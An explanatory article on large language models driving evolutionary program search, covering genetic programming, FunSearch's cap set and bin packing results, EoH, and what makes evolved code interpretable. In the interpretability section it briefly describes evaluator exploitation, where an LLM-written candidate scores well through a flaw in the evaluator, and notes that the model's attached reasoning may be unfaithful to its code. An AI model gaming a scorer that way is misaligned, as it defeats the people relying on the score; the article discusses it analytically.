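# Large language models in evolutionary loops: evolved code, evolved reward functions and their interpretability

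## How a language model can drive evolution, and what "interpretable" means

In an LLM evolutionary loop, a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code, repeatedly rewrites computer programs to search for better ones. A fixed program called the evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the better versions go back into the model's prompt for the next round. Researchers have used such loops to search for mathematical constructions (Google DeepMind's FunSearch) and for reward functions that train simulated robots (Eureka). Other loops have produced scientific models, packing rules and programs that control an agent directly.

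The search returns source code, which a person can follow line by line, whereas a neural network trained for the same job is normally a file of numbers. Whether this makes evolved code easier to understand depends on how much of its behavior a reader can then predict and explain.

### Evolving programs without a language model

Evolutionary computation is modelled on natural selection. The computer keeps a population of candidate solutions and gives each one a fitness score, which measures how good it is. It then chooses parents, favouring the fitter candidates (selection), and makes children by altering one parent (mutation) or combining parts of two (crossover). The children join the population and the cycle repeats.

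Genetic programming applies this plan to computer programs. *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) describes the usual form, which starts with a population of random programs stored as trees. In the tree for max(x + x, x + 3*y), the function max is at the root, the two sums are below it, and the variables and the constant 3 are the leaves. Mutation replaces a random part of the tree with new random code. Crossover replaces a random branch of one parent with a random branch of the other. Most systems choose each parent by a small tournament, in which they draw a few programs at random and take the best. The margin of victory doesn't matter, so one outstanding program cannot fill the next generation with its children.

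Mutation and crossover alter a program without regard to its meaning. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, a paper mostly from OpenAI, name this as one of the main obstacles to evolving complicated programs. A small change to code can break the program or completely alter its function, whereas a small change to a neural network's weights usually changes its output only a little. The person who sets up the search must often also choose in advance which functions, variables and control structures the programs may contain, which limits what can evolve.

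In the early 1990s, researchers began to notice that the average size of evolved programs would stay level for some generations, then grow rapidly with no matching gain in fitness. Poli and colleagues define this effect, known as bloat, as "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness". Bloated programs take more computation to run, may generalise poorly and can be hard to interpret.

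There are several competing theories of bloat. One theory is that it comes from inactive code, meaning code that never runs or whose output the program discards. Such code tends to sit in small branches near the bottom of the tree. When crossover replaces an inactive branch, the child keeps its parent's fitness, but the new branch is on average larger than the one it replaces. Another theory is that, above a certain size, long programs of a given fitness outnumber short ones, so the search drifts towards longer programs because it is more likely to sample them.

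A common remedy for bloat is parsimony pressure, which subtracts a penalty for size from a program's fitness. If f(x) is the fitness of program x and ℓ(x) is its size, selection uses f(x) − c·ℓ(x). With c = 0.1, a program of 40 nodes and fitness 20 drops to 16, while a program of 150 nodes and fitness 22 drops to 7 and loses the tournament. The right value of c depends heavily on the problem. Bloat continues if c is too small, but a value that is too large makes the search converge on tiny programs that don't solve the problem.

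### What changes when a language model writes the edits

Lehman and colleagues kept the evolutionary loop but replaced random edits with a new mutation operator, a diff model. This is a language model trained on changes that programmers had saved on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with the short messages describing those changes. Given a program and a message, the model writes a plausible change. In the main experiment, the system picked the message at random from three fixed phrases, one of which called for a small change to the function that builds a robot.

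They also ran a small test of the operator alone. They took a correct function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two, put up to five bugs into it (four misnamed variables, and a three in place of the two), and measured how often a single mutation repaired everything. For random mutation, the success rate fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and with all five present it produced no correct program in 100,000 trials. The diff model, with 300 million parameters, could still repair all five. The test favours the language model somewhat, because programmers routinely fix misnamed variables and genetic programming normally works over many generations rather than through a single mutation. But it does isolate the model's ability to make several changes at once that only help in combination.

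For the main experiment, Lehman and colleagues evolved Python programs that build Sodaracers, two-dimensional robots made of point masses and oscillating springs. The diff model had seen no such programs in training. The evaluator simulated each robot on flat ground and measured how far it travelled. The outer loop was MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts robots by height, width and mass into a 12 × 12 × 12 grid and keeps the farthest-travelling robot found for each cell. They ran the search three times from each of four simple hand-written programs, with 1,024,000 evaluations per run, and the runs generally filled a large share of the 1,728 cells.

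In preliminary trials, however, the diff model made more useful changes when programs built the robot through a small Python class than when they filled in a bare data structure. The class was closer to the ordinary Python in the training data. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) raises a related worry that repeated edits by a language model may steer programs towards the standard forms that dominate the training data, and so narrow the search even without an imposed constraint.

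Lehman and colleagues found that prompting a general code model worked better on the bug test than their special diff model. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes current systems as using prompting too. A database holds the population, and each entry contains a program's code, its scores, the edits that produced it and the model's reasoning. Many systems divide the population into islands, groups that evolve separately, to keep the programs diverse. In a mutation, the model reads one parent and proposes a targeted edit. In a crossover, it reads two or more parents and combines their ideas instead of splicing branches of text.

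*The boring truth about AlphaEvolve*, an essay by an academic in the field, describes Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs as largely genetic programming with an LLM doing the mutation. According to the essay, an LLM tends to produce complete, valid and readable programs, which classic genetic programming often failed to do. The LLM may also write the solution it would tend to produce anyway, without drawing on the parent programs. In that case the lineage, the chain of parents from the starting program to the child, does not show where the idea came from.

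### One generation by hand

Without the details that vary between systems, the loop looks like this:

```
population = [starting programs with their scores]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parents = choose one or more programs, favouring high scores
    prompt  = task description + parents' code + parents' scores
    child   = language_model(prompt)
    score   = evaluator(child)        # run the code, return a number
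    add (child, score) to population
    if population is too large: remove a weak program
return the program with the best score
```

Suppose the task is to fill a bag that holds 10 kg with the most valuable load. A scoring rule gives each item a number, and a fixed program packs the items from the highest number to the lowest, skipping any that no longer fit. Only the scoring rule evolves. The evaluator tests each rule on one bag, with five items to choose from.

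| Item | Weight (kg) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 12 |
| B | 5 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 9 |
| D | 2 | 1 |
| E | 9 | 8 |

The population holds three rules. The rule `value` packs A and then D and scores 13. The rule `0 - weight` packs light items first, so it selects D and C and scores 10. The rule `weight` packs E, which leaves no room for anything else, and scores 8.

Selection now holds two tournaments. `value` is drawn against `weight` in the first and wins, and `0 - weight` also beats `weight` in the second. The prompt contains both winners with their scores, 13 for `value` and 10 for `0 - weight`, and an instruction to combine them into a new rule. A language model might well answer `value / weight`, the value per kilogram. For items A to E this gives 1.5, 2, 2.25, 0.5 and 0.89. C and B go into the bag, for a score of 19, the best possible. The rule `weight` drops out, and the next generation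 starts with `value / weight` at 19, `value` at 13 and `0 - weight` at 10.

Branch-swapping crossover could not have made this child, `value / weight`, because neither parent contains a division. It could have made `value - weight`, which also packs B and C for a total value of 19 on this bag. The two rules score differently on a second bag, where the choice is between one 10 kg item worth 15 and two 5 kg items worth 9 each. There, `value - weight` packs the large item for 15, while `value / weight` packs the two small ones for 18. Selection depends only on the score, so it cannot favor the better rule unless the evaluator's test cases include a bag on which the two rules score differently.

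### What the search returns

The rule `value / weight` is a heuristic, which is a quick rule for making choices in a hard problem, without a guarantee of the best answer. Interpreting other kinds of evolved artefacts means understanding different things.

| Evolved artefact | What it does when it runs | What remains to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Construction program | Outputs a mathematical object | Which pattern generates the object, and why it has the required property |
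| Heuristic | Makes the choices inside a larger algorithm | On which problems it does well, and why |
| Scientific model | Computes predictions to compare with data | Whether its terms correspond to real mechanisms or only fit the data |
| Reward function | Gives a learning agent a number after each step | What behaviour the agent acquires from those numbers |
| Programmatic policy | Chooses an agent's actions | How single choices add up to behaviour over time |

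Reward functions and policies are concepts from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step, the agent observes its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward. Its policy maps observations to actions. Training aims to find a policy with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where 0 ≤ γ < 1.

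When there are very many possible states, or the states are continuous, researchers usually represent the policy with a neural network, called a neural policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a standard training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO alternates between running the current policy in the environment to record what happens and adjusting the network's weights in small steps that make the more rewarding actions more likely. It passes over each batch of experience several times, whereas earlier methods of the same family used each sample for a single update. The resulting rule of behaviour exists only in the network's weights.

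An evolved programmatic policy chooses actions directly, so if a robot closes its gripper at the wrong moment, a reader can look for the line of code that returned that action. An evolved reward function supplies rewards to PPO during training, and the trained neural network then chooses actions without it. A reader who understands every term of the reward knows what the training encouraged, but not necessarily what the network learned.

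Evolved code can determine behaviour even less directly. In *EVOM* (2026), it defines the architecture of the policy network and of a second network that estimates future reward. The system trains each candidate architecture briefly with PPO and uses the resulting average return as its fitness. It then retrains the best architecture from scratch with a full budget. The evolved program therefore contains none of the final policy's weights, which are learned after the search ends.

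### Readable, simulatable and interpretable

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) traces the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between the objective a system optimises and what people want from it in use. In one of its examples, a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as safer than others. They were safer in the data because doctors had treated them more aggressively, so a hospital that used the model to decide who needed care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. In an LLM evolutionary loop, the objective is the evaluator's score, and a comparable failure is evaluator exploitation, where a candidate scores well through a flaw in the evaluator without doing the intended task. Inspecting the code might reveal this failure when the score cannot.

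Lipton also found that researchers used "interpretable" to mean several different things. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning still has no clear definition of an interpretable policy. It helps to distinguish three properties.

Code is **readable** if a person can follow what each line does. This is the weakest of the three properties, and ordinary source code with sensible names usually has it.

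An artefact is **simulatable** if a person can take an input and work out the output by hand in reasonable time. The term is Lipton's, and he notes that it can refer either to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for one input. For example, a decision tree sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests. A full tree ten levels deep contains 1,023 tests, but each input goes through only ten of them. Lipton concludes that no class of model is interpretable by nature, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

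*Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) defines an artefact as **interpretable** if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. The paper studies ways of summarising large sets of images, and tests the definition by measuring how accurately and quickly people assign a new image to a group. The definition also applies to programs, but prediction alone is a somewhat weak standard for them, because a user may learn from experience what a heuristic will do without knowing why that works. A fuller standard would also require the user to understand why.

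An explanation can also be easy to understand but wrong. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) likewise ties understanding to prediction, and warns that a simplified account may mislead if it is not faithful to the model. The reasoning an LLM attaches to its programs needs the same caution, because the evaluator tests only the code and a mistaken comment does not lower the program's score.

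A few lines are enough to show that readable code need not be interpretable:

```
def steps(n):
    count = 0
    while n != 1:
        n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 * n + 1
        count = count + 1
    return count
```

The function repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and counts the steps until it reaches 1. Every part of it is clear. It returns 10 for 26 and 18 for 28, and a person can confirm both on paper. For 27 it returns 111, and the number climbs as high as 9,232 on the way. A reader has to carry out the steps to get that result, because it can't be seen in the text of the function.

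With a policy, the missing understanding can sometimes be worked out. Kohler and colleagues print a small policy for MountainCar, a standard exercise in which a car must leave a valley but has too weak an engine to drive straight up the slope. With p for position and v for velocity, the policy computes three numbers and takes the action with the largest:

```
left  =  0.969*p - 30.830*v + 0.575
coast = -0.205*p + 22.592*v - 0.630
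right = -0.763*p +  8.237*v + 0.054
```

For a car at rest at p = −0.5, near the valley floor, the values are 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so the car pushes right. The policy is readable and simulatable, but it is harder to see what the car will do over the next hundred steps. With some algebra, a reader can work out that `right` exceeds `left` whenever v is greater than about 0.044p + 0.013. At p = −0.5 that threshold is −0.009, which is close to zero. The car therefore pushes roughly in the direction it is already moving, as a child does on a swing, and coasts when it is moving fast to the right. Someone who has worked this out can predict the car's behaviour and explain why it gains height.

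Kohler and colleagues call this way of writing out a policy "unfolding", and they applied it to neural networks too. A modest network for the same car, with two inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and three outputs, unfolds into 131 weighted sums containing 4,416 multiplications, with a check for negative values after each hidden unit. The result is valid Python, and every line is as readable as the three above. The code may well contain the swing, but a reader is unlikely to find it by comparing lines. A policy written as code is therefore not necessarily one that a person can understand.

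## FunSearch and the cap set problem

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, an evolutionary loop that uses an LLM to evolve code. FunSearch's main test was the cap set problem, an open problem in combinatorics, and mathematicians learned something new about the problem by reading the evolved code. The researchers also used FunSearch to evolve rules for packing bins.

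### Cap sets

A cap set is a set of vectors of length n, with entries 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lie on a line. Three distinct vectors lie on a line if they sum to the zero vector modulo 3, which happens exactly when their three entries in every position are all equal or all different. The cap set problem is to find the largest cap set for each n.

In dimension two there are nine vectors. The set {00, 01, 10, 11} contains four triples:

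| Triple | Sum modulo 3 |
|---|---|
| 00, 01, 10 | 11 |
| 00, 01, 11 | 12 |
| 00, 10, 11 | 21 |
| 01, 10, 11 | 22 |

No triple sums to 00, so this is a cap set. Each of the other five vectors would complete a line with two of its members, as 22 does with 00 and 11. The largest cap set in dimension two has four vectors.

Mathematicians know the exact maximum size of a cap set only up to dimension six, where it is 112. Dimension eight has 6,561 vectors, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate the search space at around 3^1,600, far too large for brute force.

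### How FunSearch works

FunSearch looks for a program that generates a large cap set, instead of looking for the set directly. People write most of this program in advance. The fixed part, or skeleton, is a simple greedy algorithm:

```
give every vector of length n a score, using priority(vector, n)
cap = empty set
while some vector is still allowed:
    add the allowed vector with the highest score to cap
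    rule out every vector that would now complete a line
return cap
```

Only the function `priority` evolves. The first version returns 0 for every vector, and the skeleton breaks ties in dictionary order. In dimension two, the skeleton therefore takes 00 and 01, which rules out 02, and then 10 and 11, which gives the set in the table above. In dimension eight, the same function gives the 256 vectors made up only of 0s and 1s, because any vector containing a 2 completes a line with two earlier ones. Evolution has to find a function that orders the vectors in a way that gives a larger set.

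The evaluator counts the vectors in the result. In the talk *FunSearch*, co-author Fawzi (2026) points out that the skeleton guarantees that the output is a cap set. A bad priority function therefore gives a small but valid cap set, which leaves little room for exploiting the evaluator.

For each prompt, FunSearch draws two earlier functions from its database. It names the lower-scoring one `priority_v0` and the other `priority_v1`, and adds the header of an empty function, `priority_v2`, for the model to complete. The prompt leaves out the greedy algorithm and the evaluator. The published starting function has a one-line description that mentions the cap set, so a critical review, *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (Davis, 2024), slightly overstates the case in saying that the model is never told what problem it is working on. But Romera-Paredes and colleagues also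 believe that the model makes little use of context, and describe it as a source of varied, valid programs with an occasional interesting idea.

FunSearch discards functions that crash, run too long or produce invalid output. It groups the rest into clusters with identical scores on every test input. To choose a parent, it draws a cluster, favouring high scores, and then draws a function from that cluster, favouring short ones. Length therefore matters only between functions that score the same, unlike under parsimony pressure.

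The database consists of islands, each of which begins with a copy of the trivial function. Both parent functions in a prompt come from the same island, and their child is added to that island. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the half of the islands whose best functions score lowest. It restarts each of these with the best function from a randomly chosen surviving island, replacing stalled searches with more promising ones.

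The language model was Codey, a Google model for writing code. Its weights were frozen, so any progress accumulated in the database. Romera-Paredes and colleagues preferred a fast model to a slower, better one because their results took on the order of a million samples. They estimate that an experiment with two million samples from StarCoder, an open model, would cost $800 to $1,400.

### The 512-vector cap set

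FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in dimension eight, larger than the previous record of 496. Only 4 of 140 runs found it.

The researchers then read the priority function and noticed that a vector's score depended on whether the same entry appeared at matching positions from the start and from the end. This gave them the idea of counting such "reflections", which they used to write out an explicit construction of the set by hand. Jordan Ellenberg, a co-author and an expert on cap sets, called the program "far conceptually richer than a mere list of vectors", a remark quoted in Romera-Paredes's conference talk *FunSearch* (2024). However, the construction in the paper is a manual simplification of the evolved function, and Fawzi's slides also label the program they show as simplified by hand.

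In *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$*, Holden (2026) later gave a general reason why the explicitly constructed set contains no line. Holden starts from the Hill cap, the classical cap set of 112 vectors in dimension six, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already recognised as similar to the construction. In suitable coordinates, swapping 1s and 2s in the last two positions leaves the Hill cap unchanged. Holden replaces those two positions with four. Each of the 16 vectors that had 0 in both positions gives eight new vectors, and each of the other 96 gives four, for a total of 8 × 16 + 4 × 96 = 512.

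Holden proves that this procedure turns any cap set with the same kind of symmetry into a larger cap set, and that the result here matches the FunSearch set after a change of coordinates. The procedure also produced a new record of 1,104 vectors in dimension nine, where FunSearch had only equaled the older bound of 1,082.

### Growth rates and admissible sets

The more important question is how fast the largest cap set grows with the dimension. If cₙ is the size of the largest cap set in dimension n, the capacity C is the supremum of cₙ^(1/n) over all n. For large n, the largest cap set has very roughly Cⁿ vectors.

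Joining each vector of one cap set to each vector of another gives a cap set in the combined dimension. A cap set of size s in dimension n therefore implies that C is at least s^(1/n). The 112 vectors in dimension six give 2.195, but the 512 vectors in dimension eight give only 2.181. The record in dimension eight therefore did not improve the best lower bound on C, which was already 2.2180.

That bound came from a cleverer way of combining small cap sets, which Hametner and Tyrrell (2026), in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields*, trace to the mathematician Yves Edel. It begins with three cap sets of the same dimension, A₀, A₁ and A₂. They must be such that no zero sum arises from one vector of each, or from two vectors of A₀ and one of A₁ or A₂. A pattern such as 012 then stands for every vector made by joining a piece from A₀, a piece from A₁ and a piece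 from A₂. The large cap set is the union of these products over a list of patterns. For this to work, the list must be an admissible set, which means that it meets two conditions:

- Every pattern has the same number w of non-zero entries, and no two patterns have them in the same positions.
- For any three patterns, there is a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2, or two 0s and a 1, or two 0s and a 2.

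This is enough to ensure that no three distinct vectors in the union sum to zero. If the three come from different patterns, the second condition gives a position where their pieces cannot sum to zero. If two come from one pattern and the third from another, the first condition gives a position where the shared pattern has a 0 and the other does not. The pieces there are two from A₀ and one from A₁ or A₂, which cannot sum to zero. If all three come from one pattern, they lie in an ordinary product of cap sets, which contains no line.

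For example, {012, 120, 201} is an admissible set because the entries in the first position are 0, 1 and 2. The set {011, 110, 101} is not, because every position has one 0 and two 1s.

An admissible set A(n, w) consists of patterns of length n, with at most one pattern for each way of choosing w of the n positions. A set that reaches this maximum is called full-size and written I(n, w). FunSearch built admissible sets greedily, as it did cap sets, using an evolved function to score the patterns. It found a full-size I(12, 7) of 792 patterns, which raised the bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

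### The symmetry in the code

The researchers read this function too. It handled the twelve positions, numbered from 0, in four groups of three: {0, 4, 8}, {1, 5, 9}, {2, 6, 10} and {3, 7, 11}. They then checked the 792 patterns and found an unexpected symmetry. Rotating the three entries within any single group leaves the set as a whole unchanged.

They wrote a new skeleton that builds only sets with this symmetry, so one pattern stands for all its rotations. Three entries can be filled in 27 ways, but a symmetric set allows only seven if rotations count as the same: 000, 111, 222, 001, 002, 012 and 021. The triple 011, for instance, cannot occur because its three rotations break the second condition, as in the example above. The 24 positions form eight groups of three, which gives 7⁸ or about 5.8 million candidates, compared with 3²⁴ or about 282 billion without the symmetry. Fixing the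 number of non-zero entries reduces both figures further.

| Admissible set | Patterns | Symmetry imposed | Lower bound on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(12, 7) | 792 | No | 2.2184 |
| I(15, 10) | 3,003 | Yes | 2.219486 |
| A(21, 15) | 43,596 | Yes | 2.2200 |
| A(24, 17) | 237,984 | Yes | 2.2202 |

The last set is partial; a full-size one would have 346,104 patterns. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the overall rise, from 2.2180 to 2.2202, as the largest in 20 years.

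### How much came from the code and how much from its readers

Davis considers this exchange between program and mathematician the most interesting part of the project, but gives Ellenberg "99.99%" of the credit for it. Some evidence suggests that the search deserves more credit. Three of five runs found a full-size I(12, 7), and all three sets were symmetric, although fewer than 1% of such sets are. The search therefore regularly produced symmetry before anybody read the code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues explain this by noting that a symmetric set takes less code to specify and that language models tend to write code with human traits.

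Davis also argues that the episode could not have happened without readable code. The code did draw attention to the four groups. But the researchers confirmed the symmetry by checking the set, and software that computes the symmetries of finite objects could probably have found it from the list of 792 patterns alone. The advantage of the code was that a person could notice the symmetry without looking for it.

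The readers then had to see that the symmetry was worth imposing and work out a skeleton that imposed it. FunSearch could not find I(15, 10) without it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare FunSearch with a SAT solver, a standard program that searches for true-or-false values satisfying a list of constraints. With constraints that a mathematician had devised by hand, the solver reached I(11, 7). They do not report trying the solver with the new symmetry, so it is hard to tell how much of the later gain came from the symmetry alone.

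Even with the symmetry, the search needed the language model and the evolutionary loop. FunSearch found I(15, 10) in two of five runs. A version with one parent in each prompt found it once, and versions without the skeleton, without evolution or with only one island never found it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also replaced the model with hand-designed random mutations. After more than 50 million programs, every such run was still at least 240 patterns short. FunSearch's best run was 468 short after 840 calls to the model and 75 short after 88,548, according to figures Davis obtained from the team, and it completed the set after about 1.7 million calls.

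It is harder to judge how readable the raw code was, because Romera-Paredes and colleagues say they lightly edited the functions printed in their supplement. They removed unused lines, renamed some variables and added comments, all of which make code easier to read. For example, one printed function has a variable called `n_violations`, and it is unclear whether the model or an editor chose that name.

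### Are short programs easier to understand?

Romera-Paredes and colleagues claim that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable", meaning easier to read and understand than a list of numbers. One reason they give is that most problems of interest have structure, so a short program can describe a very large solution. For example, a function of fewer than 20 lines generates the set in A(24, 17), which has 237,984 patterns. They also cite FunSearch's preference for short programs and the model's training on code written by people.

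This is a low bar, since nobody can learn much by reading a list of 237,984 patterns. The short function is plainly more readable, but that doesn't make it interpretable. For each position i of a pattern `el`, it includes this line:

```
result -= (0.02 ** el[i]) * (el[i] - el[i - 8])
```

If the entry at position i is 0, the first factor is 1, and the line adds the entry eight places earlier to the score. If the entry is 1 or 2, the factor is 0.02 or 0.0004, and the score barely changes. A reader can work this out quickly, but it is much harder to see why using the entry eight places back should lead to a large admissible set, or whether 0.03 would have worked as well as 0.02.

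Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that FunSearch succeeds because it loosely favours solutions of low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Davis objects that a brute-force program of about 40 lines could find the largest cap set in any dimension, though it would take impossibly long to run. That program is not much longer than FunSearch's skeleton and evolved function together, so shortness alone cannot explain the results. Davis also sees little evidence that the language model favours concise code, although FunSearch's rule for choosing parents explicitly favours it.

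In the 2024 talk, Romera-Paredes calls the symmetry episode "actionable interpretability". The term fits well, because reading the function gave the researchers something to do next. Romera-Paredes also describes evolved code as more understandable and predictable than a neural network, but the cap set work provides no evidence for this, since it compares programs only with lists of vectors.

### The bounds in 2026

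Evolving programs within the same framework brought only one further small gain. *X-evolve* (Zhai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write programs with adjustable parts, and found a larger symmetric set in A(27, 19) that raised the bound to 2.2203. Zhai and colleagues told the model in the prompt that the score depended on how each entry related to its mirror image and its neighbours, and they report that this hint helped the search greatly. The hint resembles what readers had found in FunSearch's functions.

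In June 2026, Hametner and Tyrrell proved that ordinary products of one fixed cap set can never give the best possible bound. Their method always improves the bound, but it changes the 2.2203 record only in the 452nd decimal place.

Other methods have since raised the lower bound further. In *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, Lu (2026) reports that the mathematician Naslund announced a bound of 2.22175, and then proves that C is greater than 2.2292. The best upper bound is still about 2.7551. In dimension eight, the largest known cap set in Holden's table still has 512 points.

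Lu's proof uses small building blocks that contain lines and combines them into a set that contains none. Admissible sets require building blocks that are cap sets, so FunSearch's skeleton ruled out this kind of construction, whatever priority function evolved.

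## Bin packing heuristics and the attempt to explain them

A cap set program only needs to output a large set, but FunSearch's bin packing programs are heuristics, which must also work well on lists of items that never appeared in the search. Understanding one means knowing what it will do with a new item and on which kinds of lists that choice works well. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025, revised June 2026), Herrmann and Pallez tried to explain three evolved heuristics and found that reading the code was enough for only one.

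### Packing items as they arrive

Bin packing is the problem of fitting items of various sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version, each item has to go into a bin as soon as it arrives, before the later items are known. Assigning jobs to machines in a computing cluster is an example.

A common approach uses a priority function. It gives a score to every bin that has room for the new item, including an empty one, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score. The classical rules are simple:

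- FirstFit chooses the first bin in the list that has room.
- BestFit chooses the bin with the least space left.
- WorstFit chooses the partly filled bin with the most space left.

Suppose an item of size 50 arrives and the list contains bins with 65, 80 and 55 units of space left, in that order. FirstFit chooses the bin with 65, BestFit the one with 55 and WorstFit the one with 80. BestFit can be written as a one-line priority function, `item - bins`.

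FunSearch evolved the priority function, starting from BestFit. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports tests on two kinds of artificial data. In the first, bins have a capacity of 150 and item sizes are whole numbers drawn uniformly from 20 to 100. In the second, bins have a capacity of 100 and item sizes follow a Weibull distribution, here a roughly bell-shaped curve centred near 40, which resembles the data in many real scheduling problems. The score is the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeds a lower bound that no packing could beat, even with all the items known in advance.

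| Test data | BestFit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 120 items | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Uniform, 1,000 items | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 3.79% | 0.03% |

FunSearch beat BestFit in all ten repeated runs on the Weibull data. *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models* (2025) describes a separate version of FunSearch that also beat BestFit on the uniform data, and Zhai and colleagues report results comparable to FunSearch's. It is therefore well established that these loops can beat BestFit on data like those they evolved on.

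### Evolving a description along with the code

*Evolution of Heuristics* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) introduced EoH, a loop that evolves a description of each heuristic along with its code. For each new heuristic, the language model first describes the main idea in about a sentence, called a "thought", and then writes a Python function to implement it. Later prompts include both the thoughts and the code of the parent heuristics.

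The model also writes the starting population, so nobody has to supply a first heuristic. In each generation, EoH uses five kinds of prompt:

- Write a heuristic as different as possible from several parents.
- Find the idea that several parents share, and build a new heuristic on it.
- Modify one parent to perform better.
- Change only the numerical settings of one parent.
- Find redundant parts in one parent and simplify it.

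For bin packing, EoH ran for 20 generations and kept the best 20 heuristics from each as its population. It used each prompt 20 times per generation, for a total of 2,000 queries to GPT-3.5-turbo. It chose a heuristic of rank r as a parent with probability proportional to 1/(r + 20), so the best was only about twice as likely to be chosen as the worst. The evaluator tested heuristics on five lists of 5,000 items drawn from the Weibull distribution.

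Liu and colleagues tested whether the thoughts helped by running variants of the search three times each. The final heuristics averaged 2.57% above the lower bound with only code in the prompts, 2.13% with only thoughts, and 0.66% with both. The thoughts helped the search, at least with this model. But they may not explain the heuristics well, because the evaluator tests only the code.

EoH also seems to need far fewer queries than FunSearch, although the size of the difference is uncertain. Liu and colleagues put FunSearch's total at around a million, but Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in the talk *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics*, put it at about 10,000 for bin packing.

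### c12, a program that can be read

Herrmann and Pallez use the name c12 for FunSearch's best heuristic for the uniform data. It is a list of eleven if-statements that depend only on how much space a bin would have left after taking the item. Merging the three that return 0.98 gives this table:

| Space left after packing | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
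| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

Suppose an item of size 50 arrives when three bins have 55, 65 and 80 units of space left. Packing it would leave 5, 15 and 30 units, so the bins score 2, 0.97 and 0.99, and the item goes into the bin with 55 units left, as it would under BestFit.

Without the 55 bin, BestFit picks the 65 bin, which leaves a gap of 15, but c12 picks the 80 bin, which leaves a gap of 30. An empty bin would also score 0.99, but c12 picks the partly filled bin because it comes earlier in the list.

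No item in the data is smaller than 20, so nothing can fill a gap of 15, but a gap of 30 can still take any item from 20 to 30. Both rules leave 95 units of free space in the two bins. BestFit's choice makes 15 of those units permanently unusable, whereas c12's choice leaves gaps of 65 and 30, which can both still take items.

The table also shows that c12 never leaves a gap of 8 to 21. An empty bin always scores 0.99, because even the largest item leaves 50 units in it, and every gap from 8 to 21 scores less. The differences between the scores 0.9, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98 therefore have no effect, and Herrmann and Pallez point out that five of the eleven branches could be removed. These branches are a small example of the inactive code that genetic programming tends to accumulate.

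Herrmann and Pallez then reduced c12 to a simpler rule: use BestFit among bins that would have at most 7 units of space left, and if there are none, use FirstFit among bins that would have more than 21 left. On 1,000 lists of 500 items, the simplified rule needed the same number of bins as c12 for 68.8% of the lists, and the difference was always less than two bins. Both beat BestFit by about 2.0% on average.

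Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already given the main idea in 2023. They noticed that several of their heuristics use the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight, and explained that BestFit may leave gaps of 18 or 19 that no item can fill. One of these heuristics uses a short formula instead of a list of thresholds. It looks quite different from c12 but makes the same two choices in the example above.

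### c14, where reading stops

FunSearch's best heuristic for the Weibull data, c14, is much shorter. Its code has four lines, the last of which only returns the scores. The other three amount to this:

```
for every bin:        f = (b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³
wherever b > s:       multiply f by −1
after the first bin:  score = f minus the f of the bin before it
```

Here s is the size of the item, b is the space left in a bin that has room for it, and c is the largest such space. The list always includes an empty bin, so c is the bin capacity. The first bin in the list keeps its value of f as its score.

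In the first line, f is large for nearly full bins and falls as b grows until b reaches c/(1 + 1/s + 1/s²), then rises slightly. For an item of size 40 and a capacity of 100, the turning point is 97.5, so f falls over almost the whole range.

The second line makes the score negative unless the item fits the bin exactly. If the function ended there, it would choose an exact fit if there was one and almost always open a new bin otherwise.

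The third line changes this by subtracting from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. Nothing about the packing problem suggests why a bin's neighbour should matter. The effect is easy to see with an item of 40 and two partly filled bins, one with 50 left and one with 70 left:

| Space left, in list order | Scores after line 2 | Final scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 70, 100 (empty) | −64.1, −25.6, −6.4 | −64.1, 38.5, 19.2 | The bin with 70 left |
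| 70, 50, 100 (empty) | −25.6, −64.1, −6.4 | −25.6, −38.5, 57.7 | The empty bin |

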